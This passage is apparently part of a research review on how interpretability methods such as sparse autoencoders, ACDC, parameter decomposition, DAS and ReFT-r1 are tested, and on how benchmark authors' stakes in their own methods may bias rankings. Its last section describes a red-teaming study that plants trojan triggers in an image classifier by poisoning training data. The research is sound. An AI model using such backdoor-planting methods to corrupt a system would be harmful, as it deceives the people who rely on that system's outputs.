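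The best-known toy models in the field, from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), were meant to show that superposition can occur, and did not test a method. They were small networks trained to compress several features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were present. When all five were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks.

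Their paper made it urgent to find a way to separate the overlapping features. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which they labelled an interim report. They reported that a sparse autoencoder could separate the features, at least on artificial data.

They generated the data themselves. They drew 512 random directions *F*<sub>1</sub>, …, *F*<sub>512</sub> in a 256-dimensional space, one for each feature. To make each artificial activation *x*, they switched on about 5 of the features, gave each a strength between 0 and 1, and added up their directions, weighted by strength. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

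The autoencoder computed coefficients *c* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and rebuilt the activation as *Dc*, where the columns of *D* are the learned directions. As usual, training minimised a loss that combined the error in the rebuilt activation with a penalty on the coefficients, weighted by α. Nearly every property of the artificial data has a counterpart in this design.

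| Artificial data | Autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Each activation is a sum of fixed directions | Its output is a sum of fixed learned directions |
| About 5 of the 512 features are present at a time | The penalty favours few active coefficients |
| Strengths are never negative | ReLU rules out negative coefficients |
| Every direction has length 1 | Every column of *D* has length 1 |
| There are 512 features | There are 512 learned directions, except where the researchers varied the number |

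This match made success more likely, but the method could still have failed the test. The loss does not include the true directions, and an autoencoder can rebuild the activations accurately from the wrong ones, as happened when the researchers set α too low. They wrote that the good results slightly surprised them.

To measure recovery, they took each true direction, found the learned direction closest to it, and averaged the cosines of the angles between them:

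MMCS = (1/*G*) Σ<sub>*g*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> cos(*D<sub>j</sub>*, *F<sub>g</sub>*)

MMCS is mean max cosine similarity, for which a perfect score is 1, and *G* is the number of true features. In 256 dimensions, 512 random directions would score only about 0.19, so a high score is not due to chance. The autoencoder recovered the features well for values of α between about 0.03 and 0.3, and it did almost as well with up to eight times as many learned directions as true ones.

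The score misses two kinds of error. It ignores learned directions that are not the best match for any feature, so an autoencoder with 4,096 directions could score 1 even if 3,584 of them were meaningless. The report acknowledges part of this problem, that MMCS ignores redundant copies. The score also ignores the size of the coefficients, which the penalty pushes towards zero. Suppose the true strength is 2 and the loss for a coefficient *c* is (2 − *c*)² + *c*. The loss is lowest when *c* is 1.5, a quarter below the true strength, although the direction may be exactly right. One of the report's authors later listed this underestimation among the method's unsolved problems.

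The researchers then tried their autoencoder on a small language model with 31 million parameters. They did not know the model's true features, so they looked for signs that had accompanied good recovery on the artificial data. On that data, autoencoders with too many learned directions had left some of them permanently inactive. On the language model, none became inactive, even in the largest autoencoder, and autoencoders of different sizes often learned quite different directions. The researchers acknowledged that the two sets of results did not match and listed possible reasons. Several concern how the artificial data was generated: it had no background noise, it had only twice as many features as dimensions, and it gave each feature a single fixed direction, which features in a real model might not have.

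Others soon replicated the work on artificial data. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication from June 2023, mentions two more, including one by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. It says the original technique worked on simulated data but struggled on real models, though the original team's *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* showed promise for extremely small models. Because the replicators worked from the same description of the artificial data, their success confirms the calculation but does not make the data more realistic.

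The interim report therefore meets the first condition but not the second. In an appendix, it compared the sparse autoencoder with only one alternative, a denoising autoencoder, and did not present the slightly better score as important. In 2023, two teams, one supervised by an author of the report, applied sparse autoencoders to language models and claimed that the method was superior. The teams based this claim on how easily people or other AI models could describe the latents in words, not on the artificial data.

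Later tests cast doubt on such evidence. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied the method to language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. The latents were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models, and standard measures of quality were broadly similar. A good score on these measures therefore cannot show that an autoencoder has found what a network learned. The latents from a random network may well still mean something, because the network passes on some of the structure of its input text.

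A partial answer key exists for OthelloGPT, a network trained on the moves of Othello games. The title of a research report from March 2024 gives its result: *Sparse Autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*. This is much weaker than the near-complete recovery of 512 artificial features, although a single poor result may reflect how one autoencoder was set up. This case comes closest to meeting the third condition, but the result weakened the claim that the method can recover features rather than the claim that it does so better than its rivals.

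### Circuit discovery on other people's testbeds

Researchers used to search by hand for circuits, the connections in a network that produce a particular behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a program that automates part of this search. ACDC treats the network as a diagram of components joined by connections, starts at the output, and works backwards. At each connection, it replaces the signal with one from a different input, or with zero, and measures how much the network's output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. The connections that remain are the proposed circuit.

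To test such a program, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know. *Tracr* (2023) makes one by translating a short, human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Researchers then know the circuit exactly, because it is the program they wrote. The paper recommends such networks as test cases for interpretability tools, but warns that they are less expressive, efficient and realistic than trained ones, and that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way.

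ACDC's developers tested it on networks compiled with Tracr. The ACDC and Tracr papers have no author in common, so this part of the evaluation does not meet the first condition. ACDC fully recovered the toy models' circuits when it replaced signals with zeros, but users have to choose the replacement themselves, and for a network they do not understand, they have no known circuit to guide that choice.

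The developers also tested ACDC on circuits that researchers had found by hand in language models. One of these circuits identifies indirect objects, as when a model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The method and the benchmark were less separate here, because Arthur Conmy, who led the work on ACDC, had also helped find that circuit. The hand-found circuits are also a less certain answer key, since the researchers may be the ones who made the mistake if ACDC misses a connection they listed or adds one they did not.

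The paper concludes that ACDC and an existing method, subnetwork probing, both recovered most of the circuit, and that ACDC can automate part of the work. It barely claims that ACDC is better. But three years later, a survey by other researchers, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (July 2026), reports that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for the indirect-object task and another task without human intervention. Something similar happened to the interim report on sparse autoencoders, which very tentatively estimated that the small language model might hold more than 100,000 features. One author later regretted publishing the number because many readers had read too much into it despite the warnings.

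### Parameter decomposition and its answer key

Braun and Sharkey, two of the researchers behind the interim report, later worked on parameter decomposition. This approach splits up a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training and then keeps, instead of its activations, which change with every input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. APD expresses all of a network's weights as a sum of components and trains the components to meet three criteria: they should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. For example, if one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, deleting it should not change the network's output on sentences about anything else.

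The developers tested APD on three toy models, the one by Elhage and colleagues and two new ones. They reported that APD found the true mechanisms in all three, to within a small error.

However, the researchers chose the task and training found the weights, so nobody had planted these mechanisms as a programmer plants a circuit with Tracr. In the model with five features and two dimensions, the weights form a table *W* with two rows and five columns. Braun and colleagues took the true mechanisms to be five tables, each with one column of *W* and zeros everywhere else. They argued that these were reasonable candidates because they add up to *W*, only one of them is necessary when one feature is present, and each is very simple. APD's training rewards the same three properties.

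The answer is still hard to dispute in this small model, because each column multiplies a single feature and contributes nothing to the internal activations when that feature is absent. But APD's match with this answer mainly shows that the training procedure works. It gives little independent evidence that the criteria pick out the right mechanisms in networks where people might disagree about the answer.

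Later in 2025, three of the same researchers introduced a successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split each table of weights into very simple pieces, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. For every input, small helper networks predict how important each piece is, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a piece has importance *g*, training multiplies it by

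*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 therefore stays intact, while one with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. The network's output should stay the same in spite of these cuts, and a penalty on *g* pushes the helpers to declare as many pieces as possible unimportant.

In the new paper, the researchers tested SPD on all of APD's toy models and on harder ones they had added. The direction score in the table is the MMCS from the interim report. The length score compares the size of the recovered weights with that of the originals. Both scores should be 1.

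| Toy model | Who designed it | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | Elhage and colleagues | Direction 0.998, length 0.893 | Direction 1.000, length 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | Elhage and colleagues' design | Direction 0.996, length 0.935 | Direction 1.000, length 1.010 |
| The same two models with an extra layer that changes nothing | SPD's developers | Failed | Direction 1.000 in both, length 0.992 and 1.031 |
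| Compressed computation, one layer | APD's developers | One component per input | One piece per input in the first weight table only |
| The same task spread over two layers | APD's developers | As with one layer, with more errors | As with one layer |
| The same task spread over three layers | SPD's developers | Struggled | Succeeded |

The direction score is a weak test in two dimensions. SPD had 20 pieces available for the five-feature model, and 20 random directions in a plane would score about 0.98 on average. The results in ten dimensions are more convincing, and so is the length score, on which SPD clearly improved.

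SPD meets the first two conditions. Its developers claim that it is more scalable and robust than APD and better at identifying the true mechanisms. They support this claim only with toy models. They or their earlier team had designed most of these, and they chose additional models on which APD has trouble. However, unlike most developers in the biological studies, they had also built the rival method, so APD probably did not fail because they lacked skill in using it.

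A result from SPD changed the expected answer for the compressed-computation model, which has 50 neurons between two tables of weights. APD had split both tables into about 100 components, roughly one per input. SPD split the first table the same way but treated the second as a single large mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they had originally been unsure which answer was right for the second table. After seeing SPD's result, they concluded that APD's answer was wrong and attributed the error to a badly chosen setting.

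They may be right. SPD produced about 100 pieces in the second table when they made its penalty too strong, but its reconstruction of the output also got worse, which counts against that answer. However, the true mechanism was supposed to test the methods, and here a method helped to decide what it was. The earlier paper had also reported success on this model, so the two papers presented different answers as correct.

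### The dispute over compressed computation

A more basic disagreement was about what the compressed-computation model does. Its task is to turn each of 100 inputs *x<sub>i</sub>*, with values between −1 and 1, into *x<sub>i</sub>* + ReLU(*x<sub>i</sub>*). A shortcut carries the inputs straight to the output, so the 50 neurons only have to compute the ReLU part. A simple solution would use one neuron for each of 50 inputs and ignore the other 50. An ignored input has an average squared error of 1/6 when it is present, so the average over all 100 inputs would be 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network's error was lower, about 0.06, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, which would make it an example of computation in superposition.

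In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues (2025) traced the advantage to the shortcut. The model's inputs pass through a 1,000-dimensional space along 100 random directions. These directions overlap slightly, with a typical cosine of about 0.03, so each output receives its own input plus a little of all the others. The neurons can reduce the error by cancelling this mixing. In effect, their targets are ReLU(*x*) + *Mx* instead of ReLU(*x*), where the matrix *M* describes the mixing.

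Bhagat and colleagues trained simpler networks on these targets and varied the size of *M*. The advantage over the simple solution was small with little mixing, grew with more mixing up to a point, and vanished when they removed *M*. To test whether mixing merely helps the network find a clever solution during training, they trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it. The error rose to the level of the simple solution or above, so the network had not learned a way of computing 100 clean functions.

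The developers of APD had chosen the width of 1,000 because at that width the trained network beat the simple solution. They took this as a sign of the phenomenon they wanted to study, but the later analysis showed that it could have another cause. Their choice differs from the deliberate search that made AINET look good, because they adjusted the testbed and not the result of their method. They had also suspected that their model might differ from computation in superposition but could not settle the question, so they used the separate term "compressed computation" to avoid confusion.

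The correction came partly from inside the group, since Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's developers, supervised the trainees who did the new analysis. He had no obvious interest in finding fault with the model, so the finding is more credible than a similar one from a competitor. It also suggests that people who know a testbed well may be the best at finding its faults, if they keep looking after publication.

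APD and SPD may still have described this network correctly. It responds to all 100 inputs, and the components that SPD found for the first table use the neurons in nearly the same way as the original network. But the experiment no longer shows that these methods can take apart a network that computes more functions than it has neurons. A footnote in the SPD paper refers readers to Bhagat and colleagues for further discussion of how the network may work, but the paper still lists the model among those with known mechanisms.

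In 2026 other researchers repaired the toy model. They removed the shortcut and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Suppose a network can either handle one input perfectly and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.8. The sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 1.28 in the second, so ordinary training favours ignoring an input. With fourth powers the sums are 1 and about 0.82, so training favours handling both inputs partially. The repaired network handles all 100 inputs about equally well and represents each with five to seven neurons. The researchers worked out most of its mechanism without using APD or SPD, which gives a more independent standard for judging the decomposition methods they plan to test on it. The idea of changing the error measure came from a comment by Lucius Bushnaq, a developer of both APD and SPD.

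### From toy models to a small language model

In May 2026 Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues announced a third method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), and applied it to a small language model. Like SPD, VPD predicts how important each piece is, and it adds a remainder term so that the pieces always sum exactly to the original weights (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026). They say in the announcement that VPD greatly improves on both earlier methods and that the approach is more or less ready for use at scale on models people care about.

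*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which presented a competing method soon after VPD, describes VPD as the state of the art but states that it can decompose only a four-layer toy model. VPD's developers call this model a small language model. On larger models, according to the paper, VPD's components are impossible to interpret and work badly for editing the network.

This is the closest thing to the third condition for parameter decomposition, but it is weak evidence. The paper introduces a rival method, so its authors benefit if VPD looks limited, and they may have run VPD with unsuitable settings. It also tests VPD on larger models, where a method can fail even if nobody exaggerated its success on small ones. The APD and SPD papers both say that scaling remained unsolved. The VPD announcement is more confident, and a neutral team would have to run VPD on larger models to show whether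 that confidence was justified.

### Toy models as minimum tests

Developers can reasonably defend testing a method on their own toy models as a minimum test, like a proof of concept in statistics. A method that cannot find five known features in two dimensions is unlikely to work on a language model, but passing the test does not show that it is the best method.

The interim report on sparse autoencoders fits this defence well. Its authors asked whether the method could work at all, then applied it to a language model in the same report and described the mismatch. The ACDC paper mostly fits too. The APD paper makes a slightly stronger claim, presenting its three successes as a demonstration of the method's effectiveness, but it compares APD with other techniques only in theory. For example, it points out that standard ways of factorising a table with two rows can find at most two components,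 so they could never find five.

The SPD paper goes further and ranks two methods, APD and SPD, by their results on toy models, which makes the toy models a benchmark. The defence still applies to the APD half of this comparison. If APD fails on a simple network even when its own developers run it, that is strong evidence against APD. SPD's success on the same network shows only that it has not failed yet.

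The defence also requires a test that a method can fail under the conditions in which it will later be used. Braun and colleagues had to change how APD calculates importance to get their results on the five-feature model, and the change did not help elsewhere. The SPD paper adds that APD finds the right mechanisms only when its settings, including the expected number of active components, fall within a very narrow range. Developers know this number in a toy model but nobody knows it in a language model, so a method can pass the minimum test with information that its users will never have. The interim report dealt with this problem better. Its team looked for ways to choose the settings without the answer key, checked them against the key on artificial data, and only then tried them on the language model, where the results were unclear.

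A toy model can provide a fair test if researchers commit to their methods and predictions in advance. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ways of grouping SPD's small pieces into complete mechanisms. He registered a measure called Fisher cosine as his primary method and predicted that it would recover the known mechanisms better than the simpler rule of grouping pieces that are important at the same time. The simpler rule did better, as the paper's title reports. Mayner took the mechanisms from previously published toy models and published the result through Goodfire, the company that SPD's developers had joined. Registration prevented him from changing the test after seeing the result, but the test did not come from an independent group.

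## Shared interpretability benchmarks and their authors' own methods

A shared benchmark leaves developers less freedom to choose a test that suits a new method. But in interpretability, the people who build benchmarks have often developed methods too. If they include one of their own methods in the comparison, they are in much the same position as researchers who test a new method in the paper that introduces it.

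### RAVEL and its scoring rule

When a language model reads "Paris", its activations carry information about attributes of the city such as its country, language and continent. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether interpretability methods can find the part of the activations that encodes one attribute and none of the others. Its data cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

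Suppose a method identifies a part of the model as the place where it stores a city's continent. To test this, the researchers give the model a prompt that asks for the continent of Paris, but set that part to the value it takes when the model processes text about Tokyo. If the identification is correct, the model should answer "Asia". They make the same replacement while the model completes a sentence about the language people speak in Paris, and the answer should still be "French". The cause score is the share of prompts on which the targeted attribute changes as it should, and the isolation score is the share on which the other attributes stay the same. The benchmark's overall score is the average of the two.

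Atticus Geiger and four colleagues had published a method for this kind of search in 2023, called distributed alignment search (DAS). It learns a few directions in the activations, chosen so that replacing the values along them changes the model's answer as intended. Three of the five, including Geiger, also worked on RAVEL, and the RAVEL paper introduced an extension, multi-task DAS (MDAS). For an attribute *A*, MDAS minimises

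*L*<sub>cause</sub>(*A*) + the average of *L*<sub>isolation</sub>(*B*) over all other attributes *B*

The first term penalises failures to change *A*, and the second penalises unwanted changes to the other attributes. Ordinary DAS uses only the first term. The two terms correspond to the two halves of the benchmark's score, so MDAS optimises almost exactly what the benchmark measures.

MDAS came first, with 60.1 per cent on entities that were not in its training data and 65.6 per cent on new prompts. DAS came second, with 56.5 and 57.3 per cent. A sparse autoencoder scored 48.6 and 46.8 per cent, and replacing all the activations at that point in the model scored about 40 per cent.

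Training for the property that users want is legitimate, and MDAS was tested on new entities and prompts. But its first place is weak evidence of how it would do on a measure that somebody else had chosen. Better evidence for the idea comes from its effect on another method. When Huang and colleagues added the isolation term to differential binary masking, which selects individual neurons, the score rose by 1.5 points on new entities and 4.1 on new prompts.

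The sparse autoencoder's low score is also hard to interpret. The autoencoder learned its latents without any information about the attributes, and a simple classifier then picked the relevant ones. DAS and MDAS learned from examples of the correct answer after each replacement. Huang and colleagues call it unsurprising that methods with more supervision did better.

### InterpBench and a reversed ranking

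Tracr compiles programs into networks whose weights and activations are mostly zero, unlike those of trained networks. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new networks to implement known circuits. During training, they replaced one component's activation with its value on a different input, and trained the network so that its output changed as the known circuit's would. A network could do this and still compute part of the answer outside the circuit, so they also penalised changes in the output when they replaced a component outside it.

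This produced 86 small networks with planted circuits and more natural-looking weights. The planted circuits may be incomplete, because setting some components outside them to zero changed the output, though many researchers consider that test unreliable.

Gupta and colleagues compared five existing circuit-discovery methods on 16 of the networks and did not introduce a new one. ACDC did best, though its lead over a version of edge attribution patching (EAP) that uses integrated gradients was not statistically significant. One of the four researchers, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, had helped to develop ACDC.

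ACDC replaces the signal on each connection and measures the effect, whereas EAP estimates the effect from gradients, which describe how the output would respond to tiny changes. The gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained the networks until they followed the circuits perfectly. They note that the small gradients could explain why ordinary EAP and another gradient-based method, subnetwork probing, did worse than ACDC. They had also used ACDC to check that their networks were realistic, by comparing how accurate different networks remained after losing the components that ACDC rejected. ACDC therefore helped validate the benchmark on which it ranked first, though this did not necessarily make the circuits easier for it to find.

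On InterpBench, ACDC was significantly better than ordinary EAP, which reversed an earlier result. Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy had introduced EAP in a 2023 paper, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Buchka and colleagues counted reversals of this kind, but here the second comparison was not neutral, because Garriga-Alonso had a stake in ACDC. The first comparison was also unusual, because Conmy had led the work on ACDC before he helped to develop EAP and so had a stake in both methods.

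### AxBench, where prompting won

Steering means changing a model's activations so that its answers move towards a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods with two ordinary ways of controlling a model, asking for the concept in the prompt and fine-tuning (training the model further on examples). It used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with two layers in each and 500 concepts per layer.

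A second language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, 3/(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*), or zero if any grade is zero, so a fluent answer that follows the instruction but omits the concept scores zero. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5.

The paper also introduced a method, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept from labelled examples and is trained both to detect the concept in a text and to produce text about it. Prompting beat ReFT-r1 at steering in all four combinations of model and layer. The gap was smallest at layer 10 of the smaller model (0.698 against 0.633) and largest at layer 31 of the larger one (1.072 against 0.401). LoReFT, a fine-tuning method that Wu and others had published in 2024, also beat ReFT-r1 in all four.

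In their abstract, Wu and colleagues call ReFT-r1 competitive on both of the benchmark's tasks. That description is generous for steering, where its average score was 61 per cent of prompting's. On the other task, detecting whether a text contains a concept, it did not differ significantly from two simple methods, a standard linear classifier and the difference between average activations with and without the concept.

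ReFT-r1 clearly beat sparse autoencoders at steering, averaging 0.543 against their 0.165. The design favoured the autoencoders in one respect, because all the concepts came from descriptions of their latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to match it. But another program had written those descriptions, and many may have been shallow or wrong. Wu and colleagues say this partly explains the autoencoders' poor scores.

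The supervised methods had a different advantage, because they learned from 144 examples per concept that language models had generated in much the same way as the texts in the detection test. Even a classifier that only counts words had an AUC of 0.914 at detection, compared with 0.938 for ReFT-r1 and 0.695 for the autoencoders. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose better latents, the autoencoders' AUC rose to 0.917. The autoencoders' steering score did not improve, so latents that detect a concept well are not necessarily good at producing it.

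### Replies on behalf of sparse autoencoders

A few months later, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offered the explanation that some latents mainly respond to the model's input, others mainly influence its output, and few do both. To find latents that influence output, they amplify each one while the model processes a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and measure how much more likely the words linked to that latent become. They discard latents with a small effect. In the table below, the last two rows are their own results on the larger model, and the others are the scores from the original AxBench paper.

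| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Sparse autoencoder, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun with the strictest selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |

With selection, the autoencoder scored about three times as high as it had originally, and at layer 31 it outscored ReFT-r1. However, about 29 per cent of the gain at layer 20 and 75 per cent at layer 31 had already appeared when Arad and colleagues reran the autoencoder without selection. They suggest that they may have drawn different instructions, since Wu and colleagues had not released theirs, or that the grading model is unstable. Either could also have changed ReFT-r1's scores, but Arad and colleagues did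 not rerun it.

The selected score also appears to cover only the concepts whose latents passed the filter, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts. ReFT-r1 would also score higher if the concepts on which it works badly were excluded. So the reply is good evidence that the choice of latents matters, but weaker evidence that sparse autoencoders match ReFT-r1.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They matched each latent to the tag, such as "baseball", that best fitted the posts on which it was active. They tuned this procedure on one layer of the model and seven of the sites, and kept a second layer and four more sites for testing. Steering with the matched latents came close to LoRA's AxBench score, but prompting still scored higher.

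This comparison has a similar weakness, because LoRA's score comes from the original concepts while the autoencoders were tested on simpler ones, on which prompting also did better than before. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that simpler labels cannot explain all of the autoencoders' improvement, because the autoencoders nearly caught up with prompting on the grade for including the concept. They also found answers that the grading model had given a zero for the concept even though the text was about that concept or a closely related one. Unlike Arad and colleagues, they broadly reproduced the original results when they reran the autoencoders with the automatic descriptions.

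*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy, and proposes another. All three replies thus introduce their own selection procedure and show that sparse autoencoders do better with it. If each procedure is tested only by the people who proposed it, there is no independent ranking of them.

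### SAEBench and a stake in most of the competitors

For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs and compared them on eight measures. They argued that researchers had relied too much on one trade-off, between how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs the activations and how few latents it uses at a time.

Another measure concerns feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder can activate fewer latents by using one for "pig" and another for "mammal, except pigs". Anyone who relies on the second latent to detect mammals will then miss the pigs. A Matryoshka autoencoder is meant to avoid such gaps by learning broad and narrow features at the same time.

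Matryoshka autoencoders came first on five of SAEBench's eight measures with 40 to 200 latents active at a time, the usual range. They did worse than several other designs at reconstructing activations. Neel Nanda, one of the three people who introduced the Matryoshka design in December 2024, also co-wrote SAEBench and helped choose its measures.

Two of the five wins were on existing measures, one was on a measure the SAEBench team had adapted, and two were on measures the team had invented. The invented measures test whether deleting a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact. This is a reasonable property to want in an autoencoder, but it is also close to what the Matryoshka design is meant to produce.

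The choice of language model also mattered. On one of the invented measures, the Matryoshka advantage appeared on Gemma 2 but not on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues reported this discrepancy openly, and based their main comparisons on Gemma because they think the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly. Their explanation is plausible, but they chose the model that separates the designs more clearly and on which a co-author's design performs best.

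However, Nanda had also helped to develop three of the other designs, and Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and Samuel Marks of the SAEBench team had helped to develop a fifth, P-annealing. Only two of the seven designs came entirely from other people. If all seven were equally good, one of Nanda's four would have a 57 per cent chance (4/7) of coming first on a given measure, so a win for one of them is weak evidence of favouritism. P-annealing came second to last at rebuilding activations when few latents were active, even though SAEBench's two lead authors had worked on it.

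### MIB and artificial data in 2026

*MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 2025) is broader, covering both circuits and the variables a network uses in its computation. Geiger, the lead developer of DAS, co-wrote it. The paper concludes that attribution methods are valuable for finding circuits, but questions whether sparse autoencoders help locate known variables, the task DAS was designed for.

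The first conclusion need not conflict with InterpBench, where EAP with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC. The second agrees with RAVEL, where DAS had scored higher than a sparse autoencoder. Geiger worked on both benchmarks, so the agreement is less independent than it looks. But the MIB team also included Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, who had reasons to hope sparse autoencoders would do better. All three defended the use of sparse autoencoders for steering at about the same time, and Mueller and Belinkov had earlier helped to develop a way of finding circuits made of autoencoder latents.

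*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) returns to artificial data, where researchers know every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that earlier artificial tests were too small, too unrealistic and different in every paper. Their larger data sets include features that occur together and features that form hierarchies, such as "mammal" and "pig". They present the benchmark as a minimum test because its activations are, by construction, sums of feature directions.

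On these data, they reproduced several problems that researchers had seen in language models, including autoencoders that reconstruct activations well but learn poor latents. This makes the data more credible than the 512 artificial features of the 2022 interim report, but not neutral. Because the data contain hierarchies, they will probably favor designs built for hierarchies, such as Matryoshka autoencoders. Whether that is fair depends on how common hierarchies are in real models.

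Artificial data could also help answer the question in the title of *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Because researchers know which features they planted in the data, they could build a perfect autoencoder from those features, along with deliberately damaged versions. A sound measure should rank the perfect one first and the damaged ones near the bottom, and this test doesn't depend on which real design anyone prefers.

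### What the author lists show

The table lists the six benchmarks. The third column shows competing methods that at least one of the benchmark's authors had helped develop.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Authors' own methods | Result | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (2024) | Changing one attribute of an entity without changing others | MDAS (new), DAS | First and second | MIB also questions sparse autoencoders for a similar task |
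| InterpBench (2024) | Finding planted circuits | ACDC | First, level with one form of EAP | MIB supports attribution methods |
| AxBench (2025) | Steering a model and detecting concepts | ReFT-r1 (new), LoReFT | Steering: LoReFT second and ReFT-r1 fifth of 12. Detection: ReFT-r1 level with the best | Two replies report better steering by sparse autoencoders, but still behind prompting |
| SAEBench (2025) | Eight properties of sparse autoencoders | Matryoshka, P-annealing and three others | Matryoshka first on five of eight measures | SynthSAEBench shows a similar gap between rebuilding activations and learning good latents |
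| MIB (2025) | Finding circuits and known variables | DAS | Sparse autoencoders, a rival approach, did poorly | RAVEL had ranked DAS above a sparse autoencoder |
| SynthSAEBench (2026) | Recovering planted features | None named in its abstract | Reproduced known weaknesses of sparse autoencoders | SAEBench had also found that better rebuilding does not ensure better latents |

On RAVEL, InterpBench and SAEBench, a method that shared an author with the benchmark ranked first or tied for first. Shared authorship makes bias possible, but these results do not show that it occurred, because expertise could produce the same pattern. Someone who has spent a year on the problem of isolating attributes, for example, may well design both the best test and the best method for it.

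The six benchmarks also have overlapping authors, so they are not independent cases. Geiger worked on RAVEL, AxBench and MIB, Garriga-Alonso on InterpBench and SynthSAEBench, and David Chanin on SAEBench and SynthSAEBench. A small group's habit of thought, such as a preference for supervised methods, could affect several rows of the table.

Several results are evidence against a simple charge of bias. Wu and colleagues reported that plain prompting beat their new method. Karvonen and colleagues state that simpler methods outperform sparse autoencoders on several of SAEBench's tasks, although most of the team had worked on sparse autoencoders. Also in 2025, researchers who had helped develop sparse autoencoders published disappointing results for them in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and Google DeepMind, which had released the Gemma Scope collection, published negative results too. These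 findings about sparse autoencoders are more convincing than similar ones from the developers of DAS or ReFT-r1, because they came from people who had reason to hope for the opposite.

The authors were mostly candid about whole approaches, however, and researchers can admit that an approach is weak while still overrating their own version of it. The authors' favoured method still tended to win within its class. ReFT-r1 was the best of the steering methods that work on activations, and Matryoshka was the best autoencoder on most measures.

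To measure such an effect, researchers would need a paired design like the one Buchka and colleagues used. Only two pairs of comparisons from the benchmarks above come close to that design. EAP beat ACDC in the paper that introduced EAP but lost to ACDC on InterpBench. ReFT-r1 beat sparse autoencoders in the paper that introduced ReFT-r1. When Arad and colleagues selected the autoencoders' latents, ReFT-r1 kept its lead at one layer and lost it at the other. In both cases the second comparison came from people with a stake in the older method, so neither pair can show how much of the original lead came from the developers' choices.

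## What an independent test of interpretability methods would look like

To learn how much of a method's lead comes from its developers' choices, researchers need a test that the developers did not build and whose answer they do not know. The DREAM challenges provided such tests in systems biology. Since 2023, interpretability researchers have organised several tests that share some features of the DREAM challenges, but none had all of them.

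### Secret triggers in an image classifier

A trojan is a fault planted in a network so that a particular trigger in the input causes a wrong output. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted twelve trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They changed a small share of its training data so that, for example, it learned to label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Four of the triggers were everyday objects like the fork, four were small patches pasted into a picture, and four were visual styles such as wood grain.

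They then tested methods that generate pictures of whatever makes the network choose a given class. For each method, 100 people looked at the generated pictures and tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The best of the seven existing methods was one that Stephen Casper, the lead author, had published with two co-authors in 2021. The paper also introduced two new variants of it.

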